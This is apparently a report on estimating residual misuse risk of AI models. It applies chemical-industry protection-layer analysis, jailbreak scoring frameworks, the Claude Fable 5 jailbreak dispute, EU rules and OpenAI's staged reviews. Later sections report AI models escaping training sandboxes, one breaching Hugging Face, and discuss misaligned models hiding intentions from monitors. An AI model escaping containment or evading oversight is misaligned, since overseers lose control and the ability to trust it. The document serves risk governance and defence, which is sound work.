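These experiments concern programming errors, so they can't supply a figure for jailbreaks. But they make it a poor default to assume that safeguards fail independently, even when they come from different suppliers. Dung and Mai also tentatively find that many failure modes overlap among seven techniques meant to keep advanced AI from causing harm. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover classifiers against misuse.

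### Independence tests from the chemical industry

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often an accident will happen despite a plant's safeguards. They multiply the frequency of an initiating event, such as the failure of a gauge on a fuel tank, by the probability that each protection layer will fail when needed. This is the residual risk formula with a separate *q* for each layer. If three layers fail one time in 10, one time in 10 and one time in 100, together they let through one event in 10,000. Engineers have rules for deciding when they may multiply these probabilities.

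*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the method's originators, describes the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate that is valid only if the analyst follows strict rules. The most important rule is that the layers must be independent. If they aren't, the analyst can't use LOPA and must turn to event trees or fault trees, which trace how failures combine. The analyst also can't count the same work group twice in one scenario, so a second operator on the same shift usually adds no credit.

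*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), written by a British group after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, sets three tests for a protection layer. The layer must be effective, meaning it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time without help from another layer. It must be independent of the other layers and of the initiating event. It must also be auditable, so people can check whether its performance has declined. In the simplest form of the analysis, two layers that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one. A more detailed form accepts "sufficient" independence, but only after a thorough study of how each part could fail.

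British regulators found that companies struggled with these rules. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes two tank alarms that depend on the same valve to stop the flow. If the valve fails, both layers of protection fail, even if one is labelled "independent".

The same tests would remove much of the credit that a developer might claim for a long list of AI safeguards.

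| Safeguards | Possible common cause | Treatment in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifiers | Similar training examples, or the same underlying model | One layer, unless testers have attacked both together |
| Classifiers and account bans | Bans depend on the requests that classifiers flag | One layer |
| Classifiers and identity checks | Approved customers may get looser classifiers | Separate layers for the public, but one layer for approved customers |
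| Weight security and the other safeguards | Stolen weights run without classifiers, access limits or monitoring | A separate route to harm, whose risk the assessor adds |

The ban system in Clymer and colleagues' example illustrates the second row. The developer suspends and then bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, but relies on the classifiers to record those requests. A user whose jailbreak the classifiers don't recognise therefore avoids the ban as well. Monitoring that raises an alarm when nobody is available to respond would also fail the effectiveness test.

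A layer also includes everything that can disable it. Bridges and colleagues give the example of pressure relief valves, which failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time at the plants that shared data. But workers had mistakenly left a nearby shut-off valve closed about 1% to 4% of the time, which made the relief valve useless. The committee writing the industry's guidance decided that plants with this arrangement should assume a 10% failure rate until they could prove a lower one or install something more reliable.

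A settings error can leave some traffic unscreened by a classifier, and that coverage gap counts against the classifier as a protection layer. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers includes access security and management of change among the core attributes of a protection layer. For an AI developer, these would cover who can switch off a classifier and whether the same person can switch off the monitoring.

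In a presentation for Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, Chambers (2016) warned that LOPA is poorly suited to complex systems and that significant dependent failure violates its assumptions. An AI service is complex, and attackers look for weaknesses that its safeguards share. If safeguards fail the independence tests, their failure probabilities shouldn't be multiplied. Even if they pass, the safeguards should be tested together first.

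### Which assumptions matter most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when the inputs change. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using it to find the factors with the greatest effect on residual risk. The table below shows the first calculation, where the mean was 1.08 events a year, with one input at a time varied over an invented but plausible range.

| Input | Original value | Range | Expected events a year |
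|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 10 events a year | 5 to 20 | 0.54 to 2.16 |
| Probability of the weak state | 20% | 5% to 40% | 0.35 to 2.06 |
| *q* in the weak state | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.28 to 2.08 |
| *q* if the claim is right | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.02 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

The last row has little effect on the expected risk. A team could spend months trying to show that its safeguards are 99.9% effective instead of 99% and reduce the expected risk by less than a tenth. Its time would be better spent looking for a serious weakness, or limiting the damage if there is one.

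Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of changing inputs together. If the probability of the weak state is 40% and the safeguards fail completely in that state, the expected risk is about 4 events a year, twice the highest figure in either row. If the probability is 5% and *q* in the weak state is 0.1, the expected risk is about 0.15 events a year, well within the limit.

The assessor can also work backwards from the board's limit to find the highest acceptable probability of the weak state.

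| *q* in the weak state | Highest acceptable probability of that state |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | 4% |

This question is easier for the experts because they don't have to agree on whether the probability of a serious weakness is 15% or 30%, as long as they all think it is above 8%.

### The objection that the numbers are too precise

A result of 1.08 events a year looks far more exact than it is. The 20% is a judgment, the 0.5 is a round number, and the inherent risk depends on guesses about how many people would attempt a serious crime. A sceptic could reasonably say that multiplying these inputs produces another guess.

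The history of LOPA supports the sceptic. Chambers and Pearson describe an engineer who didn't know where his company's human error rates came from, only that it had always used them. They also warn that two sources with identical figures may have copied the same data, so their agreement proves little. Bridges and colleagues have seen analysts "cook" a result that was too high by adding favourable factors, many of which might not apply. They believe that an experienced team can often judge a risk at least as well without LOPA.

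But a verbal rating needs the same assumptions. In the example, an assessor who calls the residual risk "low" must believe that no more than 5% of the inherent risk gets through. If the rating depends on several safeguards, the assessor must also judge whether they would fail together. The rating leaves these beliefs unstated, and a reviewer who sees only "strong controls" has nothing specific to dispute. If the assessor instead states a 20% chance of serious weakness, the reviewer can argue for 40% and recalculate. The case for relying on an experienced team is also weaker for AI, because nobody has decades of experience with this kind of misuse.

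The numbers still need rounding, since "about 1 event a year, plausibly 0.3 to 2" is a fairer entry than 1.08. The entry should also include the 20% chance of exceeding the limit. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none, but they advise caution when the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. Settling the inputs before seeing the result, and recording who supplied each one, makes it harder for anyone to adjust them until the risk falls within the limit.

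## Keeping the rating current as safeguards weaken

An assessor calculates residual risk from tests of the safeguards, but the result may stay in the register for months after those tests end. The estimate of about 1 event a year allows for the chance that the safeguards were already weak when testers examined them, but not for the chance that they have weakened since.

### Four causes of change

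A rating can go out of date for four reasons, each with different signs: attackers learn to get around the safeguards, the developer changes the model or its settings, use spreads to new channels, or the model becomes more capable.

| Cause | Figure that rises | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn | *q* | Jailbreak reports, public discussion of a method, worse results in repeated red teaming |
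| The model or its settings change | *q* | Release records, settings logs, test results before and after the change |
| Use spreads | *q*, and often the number of attackers | Traffic from routes or customer groups that nobody has tested |
| Capability grows | Inherent risk | New capability tests |

Attackers' progress is the hardest to see from inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers track how well their detection systems perform, how sophisticated attacks are becoming and how often interventions succeed. These figures can mislead because a classifier doesn't flag attacks it misses. A fall in blocked requests could mean that fewer people are attempting misuse or that more of them are succeeding. Outside reports help distinguish these explanations. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help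 with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on which FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks had produced none.

A developer can also weaken its own safeguards by accident. Some developers use linear probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it writes an answer. The Forum notes that probes generally need retraining for each new version of the model, so keeping the old probe after an update may raise *q*. Engineers might also loosen a classifier because customers complain about blocked work.

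Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how plans for a model's use can change after a test. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to remove the model from its subscriptions and sell it only at usage-based prices, but decided in July to keep it in two groups of plans. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that a later version is also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and costs less than its predecessor. An assessor who tested only Anthropic's own service in June would have no evidence about the other services.

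More capable models raise the inherent risk even if the safeguards work as well as before. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on projects typical of paid remote work. The best model completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and Fable 5 completed 16.1% about eight months later. The index doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but a rise that large is a good reason to repeat tests of those abilities.

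### A safeguard that fails for 10 days in every 100

Suppose a safeguard with a *q* of 0.01 holds for 90 days. Someone then finds a way past it, and it stops nothing for the next 10 days, until the developer discovers the break and fixes it. If this cycle repeats, the safeguard is open 10% of the time, and its average *q* is:

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.109

In the running example, that means about 1.1 events a year, more than twice the board's limit of 0.5. But an assessor who tested the safeguard on a random day would have a 90% chance of finding it 99% effective.

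The true figure is probably worse, because the calculation spreads attempts evenly over the year. Once a method circulates, people who had given up may try again, and others may hurry to use it before the developer blocks it. In the table, the yearly number of attempts stays the same, but more of them fall in the periods when a circulating method still works.

| Share of attempts in the open periods | Average *q* | Events a year |
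|---|---|---|
| 10% (evenly spread) | 0.109 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.505 | 5.1 |

Attempts also last longer than a day. In the example, 50 of the 200 serious attackers work for six months or more, so all of them would be active during at least one complete open period. The other 150 work for about a month, which gives each a 40% chance of overlapping with one. If all 200 heard about the break immediately, and any overlap gave them what they needed, about 8 of the 10 events would go ahead. That is an upper limit, since some attackers would hear too late or need more time. But when the developer closes the break, attackers keep the answers they already collected.

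Faster detection reduces the risk considerably. The next table returns to evenly spread attempts and changes only the time each break stays open.

| Days open after each 90 days of protection | Average *q* | Events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.109 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.21 |

To stay within the board's limit, the developer has to close each break in less than four days. Strengthening the safeguard on days when it already works achieves far less. Reducing *q* on those days from 0.01 to 0.001 would lower the average only from 0.109 to 0.101. The developer can also express the limit as an allowance of about 15 fully open days a year, which an operations team may find easier to work with.

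Scheduled tests must be very frequent to find breaks that quickly. If a break goes unnoticed until the next test, it lasts on average for half the interval between tests, plus the repair time. Quarterly testing would leave each break open for about 45 days, and the average *q* would be about 0.34. Weekly testing could meet the limit, but only if engineers fixed every break almost at once and the tests included whatever new method the attackers were using.

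Developers therefore depend on outsiders to report what they find. In 2026, Anthropic opened a programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A developer that doesn't yet have a repair can also end an open period by switching off the affected capability or sending risky requests to a weaker model.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

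Jailbreaks vary so much that a developer can't treat every report as a total failure of its safeguards. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, to give companies a common way to rank them. Tom's Hardware compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. Two of the scale's four components describe severity and two describe likelihood.

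| Component | Category | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Cyberattack abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
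| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores add up to a final rating between low and critical. Capability gain counts most, and it sets a floor and a ceiling for the other components. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should still handle it through their ordinary policies. The framework is open for comment until December 21.

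The baseline for capability gain rises as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrated this in a similar draft, published in July 2026, using Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. It imagined a jailbroken model that could find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. A jailbreak that let a present-day model do the same would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

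Like the no-model baseline, a moving baseline suits questions about added risk, but it can mislead readers of a risk register because a jailbreak's score can fall over time even if the safeguard has not improved. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. An assessor who records a jailbreak score should therefore also record its date and the tools used for comparison.

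Anthropic's draft has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the initial score, for example if a fix is unlikely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it. The same rule would be useful in a risk register, where the team responsible for a safeguard may have reasons to argue for a lower score.

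### From a jailbreak score to a new residual rating

The components help an assessor estimate *q*, although neither scale produces a value for it. Capability gain and scope indicate how much of the model's dangerous ability becomes available. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery indicate how many people could use it.

Suppose the harm in the running example is a cyberattack, and a tester reports a jailbreak that scores 3 for both capability gain and scope, so anyone who has it can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. The discovery score is 0, and the assessor judges that only the 10 people who persist for a full year would find it. Those people account for 3 of the 10 events expected without safeguards. Until the developer fixes the jailbreak, the annual rate in the register should be those 3 events plus 1% of the other 7, or about 3.1.

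If someone then publishes the method in a form that novices can use, the discovery and deployment scores rise to 3, and the rate in the register should rise to 10, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed. At that rate, 10 open days would add about 0.27 events, more than half of what the board accepts in a year.

Any jailbreak with a capability gain above zero is a sensible trigger for a new residual rating. A jailbreak that scores zero should still get a short test of whether the method can produce more than the person who reported it tried to obtain. On the no-safeguards baseline, even a jailbreak that scores zero can raise *q*.

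The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, so a company needs a separate trigger for biological and chemical ones. The assessor also needs to consider what the model can access, because the consequences of a jailbreak depend on it. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its results, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak may deserve a higher rating when the model controls a company's software than when it only answers questions.

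### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of two models in June 2026, three days after their release. The US government and Anthropic had no agreed scale at the time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
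| June 12 | The US government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | Anthropic announces that the government has lifted the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

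Anthropic then tested other models on the same material and said that less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it named for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the model's unique abilities.

On that evidence, the reported jailbreak would score zero for capability gain on either draft scale, and the added risk would hardly change. A register based on the no-safeguards model could still show a failure if the safeguards were supposed to stop this kind of request, but that was disputed. The Center for AI Safety said the safeguards were supposed to block the behaviour. Anthropic called it a borderline case, inside a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

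After the model returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't stop. The classifiers should block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but not every search for vulnerabilities. A register needs such a description before the first jailbreak report arrives, because otherwise the people arguing about the rating must also argue about what the safeguard was for.

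Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the specific outputs in Amazon's report were available elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced more if someone else had used it. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the result. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 either, though its tests didn't include adaptive attacks.

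Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That percentage measures success against one known method, so it doesn't belong in the effectiveness column of a register. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Adding it changed the system, so tests of the old configuration were no longer direct evidence about the new one.

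### Rules for expiry and re-rating

An effectiveness rating needs an expiry date and a record of exactly what the testers examined. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, a cybersecurity benchmark that measures how far AI models can get when they attack real systems. Its developer, Irregular, attaches every evaluation to a timestamped snapshot of the system versions, settings, goals and scoring rules. A safeguard rating could use a similar snapshot, listing the model version, the classifier version and settings, the ways to access the model, and the attacks that testers tried.

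The expiry period should depend on how quickly the safeguard can become less effective. Ninety days is reasonable for refusal training and classifiers, which attackers probe constantly. A physical limit on how fast data can leave a building might keep its rating for a year. These periods are judgments, and a company should shorten them if its safeguards break more often than expected. An expiry date limits how long the company relies on old evidence, but it can't replace the daily monitoring that keeps open periods short.

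Some events should void a rating before it expires. The company should list them in the register before anyone has a particular result to defend.

| Event | Rating until new tests are complete |
|---|---|
| New model version, retrained classifier or looser settings | No credit for the changed safeguard, unless it passes a standard set of repeat tests |
| New sales channel, customer group or fine-tuning service | No credit on the untested route |
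| Jailbreak with a capability gain above zero | *q* of 1 for everyone who could plausibly use it |
| Publication of a working method | *q* of 1 for all attackers, until the developer shows that the method no longer works |
| Higher result in a capability test | New inherent rating, and a check that the old *q* still applies |
| Missed operating requirement, such as an alarm that nobody answered | No credit for the part of the safeguard that depended on it |

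In the last row, the developer must state what has to keep happening for a safeguard to work. This has some precedent. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's report on the safeguards for its Claude 4 models included ongoing operating requirements.

When a rating expires without new evidence, it should return toward the inherent rating in steps. One simple method is to lower the maximum credit by one grade of evidence as soon as the rating expires, and by another grade after each quarter without a new test. A maximum credit of 95% would fall to 80%, then 50%, then 10% and finally zero. In the running example, the residual risk would rise from 0.5 events a year to 2, then 5, then 9 and finally 10.

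Many safeguards will still be working when their evidence expires, so these figures will often be too high. The register should label them "evidence expired" so that the board can distinguish an overdue test from a known weakness. If the company kept the old figure instead, the team responsible for testing could skip it without its rating getting worse.

### What re-rating costs

Suppose a full independent test costs $300,000 and takes four weeks, and the developer changes its model or classifiers once a month. A full test of every change would cost $3.6 million a year, and most results would arrive just as the next version replaced the tested one. If the developer instead ran a $5,000 set of automated repeat tests on every change and a full test twice a year, it would spend $660,000 a year. These figures are invented, but the release schedule is plausible, since Anthropic replaced Fable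 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2 within about six months.

The cheaper plan's weakness is that repeat tests mostly catch old problems, so passing them should keep a rating valid until its existing expiry date but not extend it. Public testing can fill part of the gap between full tests. For example, Gray Swan runs new models through its benchmarks and keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. It has also held 19 public red-teaming competitions since September 2024 to collect new attacks.

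If every jailbreak report voids a rating and delays a product, staff will be tempted to classify reports as minor, so someone outside the product team should assign the score. The board may also start to ignore a rating that changes every week. Small changes can therefore wait for the next scheduled review, but the board should be told at once of any change that moves the risk across the board's limit.

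In the Fable 5 dispute, most customers lost access for almost three weeks, including people who used the model for harmless work, over outputs that Anthropic said much weaker models could produce. But if the report had revealed a published universal jailbreak, leaving the model online for the 18 days between the suspension and the announcement of the new classifier would have been a serious mistake. At the rates in the running example, 18 days with the jailbreak open would use up more than the whole year's allowance. In the first few hours, a developer may not know which kind of jailbreak it is dealing with. It can immediately raise the rating for the capability in the report, restrict that capability while it investigates, and lower the rating only after a new test.

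## Deciding and reporting when the residual rating is uncertain

The people who decide whether to release a model are often executives or board members who haven't seen the tests behind its rating. In the running example, the team gave its board only a rating of "low" and a residual risk of 0.1 events a year. The later calculation gave about 1 event a year, which is twice the board's limit, and a 20% chance that the safeguards have a serious weakness. The board needs to see this uncertainty before it decides.

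### A register entry that shows the uncertainty

The entry below combines the earlier figures for the example with invented details of the test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A user gets substantial help from the model with a serious crime and carries it out |
| Inherent risk | High: about 10 events a year, plausibly 5 to 20 |
| Residual risk | About 1 event a year, plausibly 0.3 to 2 |
| Risk appetite | At most 0.5 events a year |
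| Chance of exceeding the appetite | 20%, in which case the rate is about 5 events a year |
| Grade of evidence | 4: skilled outsiders attacked the complete system and found no universal jailbreak |
| Configuration tested | Model version 1.2 with the classifier settings of October 20, 2026 |
| Date of evidence | November 2, 2026; expires January 31, 2027 |
| If the classifiers fail | About 9 events a year |
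| If someone publishes the weights | About 10 events a year |
| Result | Above appetite |
| Owner | Chief risk officer |

The range of 0.3 to 2 reflects uncertainty about the inputs to the average, such as the number of attackers, so the 20% chance of a much higher rate appears on a separate line.

The team had claimed that the other safeguards would hold the rate to 1 event a year if the classifiers failed. But suppose testers switched the classifiers off and tried only undisguised requests. That test supports at most 10% effectiveness, so the team has to assume in this entry that 9 of the 10 events would go ahead. The entry shows the board how much depends on one safeguard.

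The entry needs to give the exact version because results can change greatly between versions. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's normally hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. If the entry gave only "Astra", a reader could apply one version's rate to the other and be wrong by a factor of 270.

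A busy board may want a single line. "About 1 event a year, above the limit of 0.5, with a 20% chance of 5" fits on one line and, unlike "low", gives the board something to decide.

### Three rules for accepting a risk

The simplest rule is to accept a risk if its mean is within the limit. Under a second rule, which uses a cautious upper bound, the company accepts the risk only if the assessor is at least 95% sure that the true rate is within the limit. The third rule requires a safety margin, a gap between the estimated risk and the limit to allow for error. In the table, the margin is half the limit, so the mean can be no higher than 0.25 events a year.

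The entry above fails all three rules, but other cases can pass some and fail others. In the second and third rows, the developer sells the model only to vetted customers, which keeps out three-quarters of the attackers. The last row shows the more capable model from the earlier example, which has an inherent risk of 40 events a year. Its safeguards have a 95% chance of working as claimed and a 5% chance of failing completely.

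| Case | Possible rates (events a year) | Chance of the higher rate | Mean | Mean within limit | 95% sure | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 0.1 or 5 | 20% | 1.08 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Vetted customers only | 0.025 or 1.25 | 20% | 0.27 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Vetted customers, weakness less likely | 0.025 or 1.25 | 10% | 0.15 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
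| More capable model | 0.4 or 40 | 5% | 2.4 | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The more capable model passes only under the upper-bound rule, which sounds the most cautious, even though the model's mean is almost five times the limit. The upper bound doesn't reflect how severe the worst 5% of cases are, and here the worst case is 40 serious crimes a year. A company that uses an upper bound should therefore also set a maximum for the rate that would occur if the safeguards failed.

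The mean accounts for rare disasters only if their estimated probability is roughly right. In the second row, raising the chance of a serious weakness from 20% to 40% would bring the mean to about 0.5 and use up the whole allowance. Experts could easily disagree by that much. A safety margin leaves room for such errors, which makes it the best default of the three for a harm this serious.

The size of the margin should be based on specific errors. In the earlier example, weak elicitation led testers to estimate 7 events a year instead of 10, so the true figure was about 1.4 times their estimate. If better tools or further training could also make the model 1.4 times as dangerous before the next assessment, the risk could reach about twice the estimate, and a margin of half the limit would cover both errors.

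For the public service, no test result would be enough by itself to meet that margin. Even the best grade of evidence supports at most 95% effectiveness for refusal training and classifiers, which leaves 0.5 events a year, twice what the margin allows. The developer would have to add another kind of protection or reduce the inherent risk.

### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes how developers can comply. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary and prepared by independent experts, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety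 and security chapter. The obligations in the Act itself are binding, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. For each systemic risk, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They can add other measures, such as estimates of the risk. They must also explain why their use of the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. A tier could include a limit of 0.5 events a year, but that limit couldn't replace the capability measure for the risks every signatory must assess, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

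When signatories compare a model with these criteria, they must include a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | Examples in the Code | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the risk | Capabilities improve after the assessment | The inherent risk rises from 10 to 40 events a year |
| The assessment | Weak elicitation; the past accuracy of similar assessments | Testers estimate 7 events a year instead of 10 |
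| The safeguards | "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | A 20% chance that *q* is 0.5 instead of 0.01 |

The three verbs in the last row cover different failures. A jailbreak circumvents a safeguard, and an engineer who switches off a classifier deactivates it. Subversion can include a model undermining its own safeguards, because the Code elsewhere encourages developers to defend against that ability. Signatories must also make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", so a high refusal rate on undisguised requests would be poor evidence of compliance.

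The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. A developer that has already included the chance of a serious weakness in its mean risk estimate should explain what the margin adds. Otherwise, regulators won't know whether the developer has counted that chance twice or left it out.

If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must act before proceeding. Depending on the case, it restricts, withholds or withdraws the model, adds safeguards, and then reassesses the risk. A signatory also sends the European AI Office a report on each model before release. The report must justify the decision, describe the safety margin and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk that remains with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which is close to comparing the residual and inherent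 ratings.

A developer could still rate a risk "low", because the Code allows estimates in words. That word alone wouldn't satisfy the reporting rules, but most of the fields in the register entry above would help to supply the missing information.

The main weakness is that developers choose their own limits. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, thought that fixing the limits in advance would stop companies from adjusting them just before a release. It noted that acceptable levels of risk were almost universally undefined at the time. Signatories have to publish summaries of the results only in some circumstances, which CSET criticised, so outsiders may never learn how large a margin a developer used.

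Developers can also meet the requirement for tiers without calculating a residual risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pairs each tier with a list of safeguards. For a model that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, the list includes checking that red teamers can't find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. That condition is easy to verify, but Anthropic's public challenge showed that meeting it doesn't guarantee that a larger group won't find one. METR warns that the safeguards in its template may not be sufficient for their tiers.

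OpenAI describes its compliance with the EU rules in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework, so a register entry should name the document that supplied the criteria.

### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it judges safeguards as a group. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment to customers. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. At each one, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to.

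During research, OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It therefore relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxing, which confines the model to a closed computing environment. Employees can later give the model access to the internet and to the company's messages and code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's policy. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, real-time monitoring and controls on the whole system. Because the same safeguard matters more at some stages than at others, a risk register needs a separate entry for each stage.

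OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation, and has its strongest models try to escape that isolation. It also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. In the register's terms, OpenAI had learned that the *q* of its sandbox could be 1 against its own models, so the residual risk depended on whatever else would stop the models.

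Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports two pieces of evidence for monitoring as a second layer. OpenAI replayed the activity from the July incident through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This tested the system against a known failure, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would detect new ones. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence because OpenAI hadn't staged the escape, but it is only one case.

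OpenAI can also stop a model faster than before. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. Control Room can't detect problems, so it and the monitoring system form a single layer of protection. With the September response times, at least 18 minutes could pass before anyone stopped the model, so the layer deserves credit against a 30-hour attack but little against a ten-minute one.

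Monitoring and alignment may also fail together. OpenAI says effective monitoring depends on being able to detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A badly aligned model that hid its intentions could weaken both layers, which is a reason not to multiply their failure rates.

The quality of these reviews depends on the documents they rely on. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Yet by November, according to Raj, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to have an approved safety case. A reviewer therefore needs to read the argument itself, because documents called safety cases vary greatly in strength.

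*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. It criticises AI researchers for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas engineers in other industries build the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Reviews that begin during training address part of that criticism. Outsiders could check these reviews more easily if OpenAI published the estimated risk and the limit on which it based each finding that its protections were "sufficient".

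### What to do when the range crosses the limit

A board that faces the entry above has five main options. The table shows what the first three would do to the expected risk.

| Option | Expected events a year | Chance of exceeding 0.5 a year | Rate if the safeguards are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.08 | 20% | 5 |
| Another outside test, with no weakness found | 0.5 | 5% | 5 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.27 | 20% | 1.25 |
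| New safeguard that stops half of what gets through | 0.54 | 20% | 2.5 |
| The same safeguard, if it shares the old weakness | 1.04 | 20% | 5 |
| Vetted customers and a clean test | 0.13 | 5% | 1.25 |

**Test more.** Suppose a new outside test would find a serious weakness 80% of the time if there is one. If it finds nothing, the chance of a weakness falls from 20% to about 5%:

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.048

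The mean would then be 0.33 events a year, but the 95% ceiling on credit keeps the entry at 0.5. The test also has a 16% chance of finding the weakness, which the developer can then repair. The calculation assumes that the new testers won't miss the same things as the old ones, but a team that repeats the first team's attacks probably will.

Testers also need enough access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, as saying that the assessors' scopes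 were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Until it does, a clean result from one of these teams supports only the part of the register that the team could examine.

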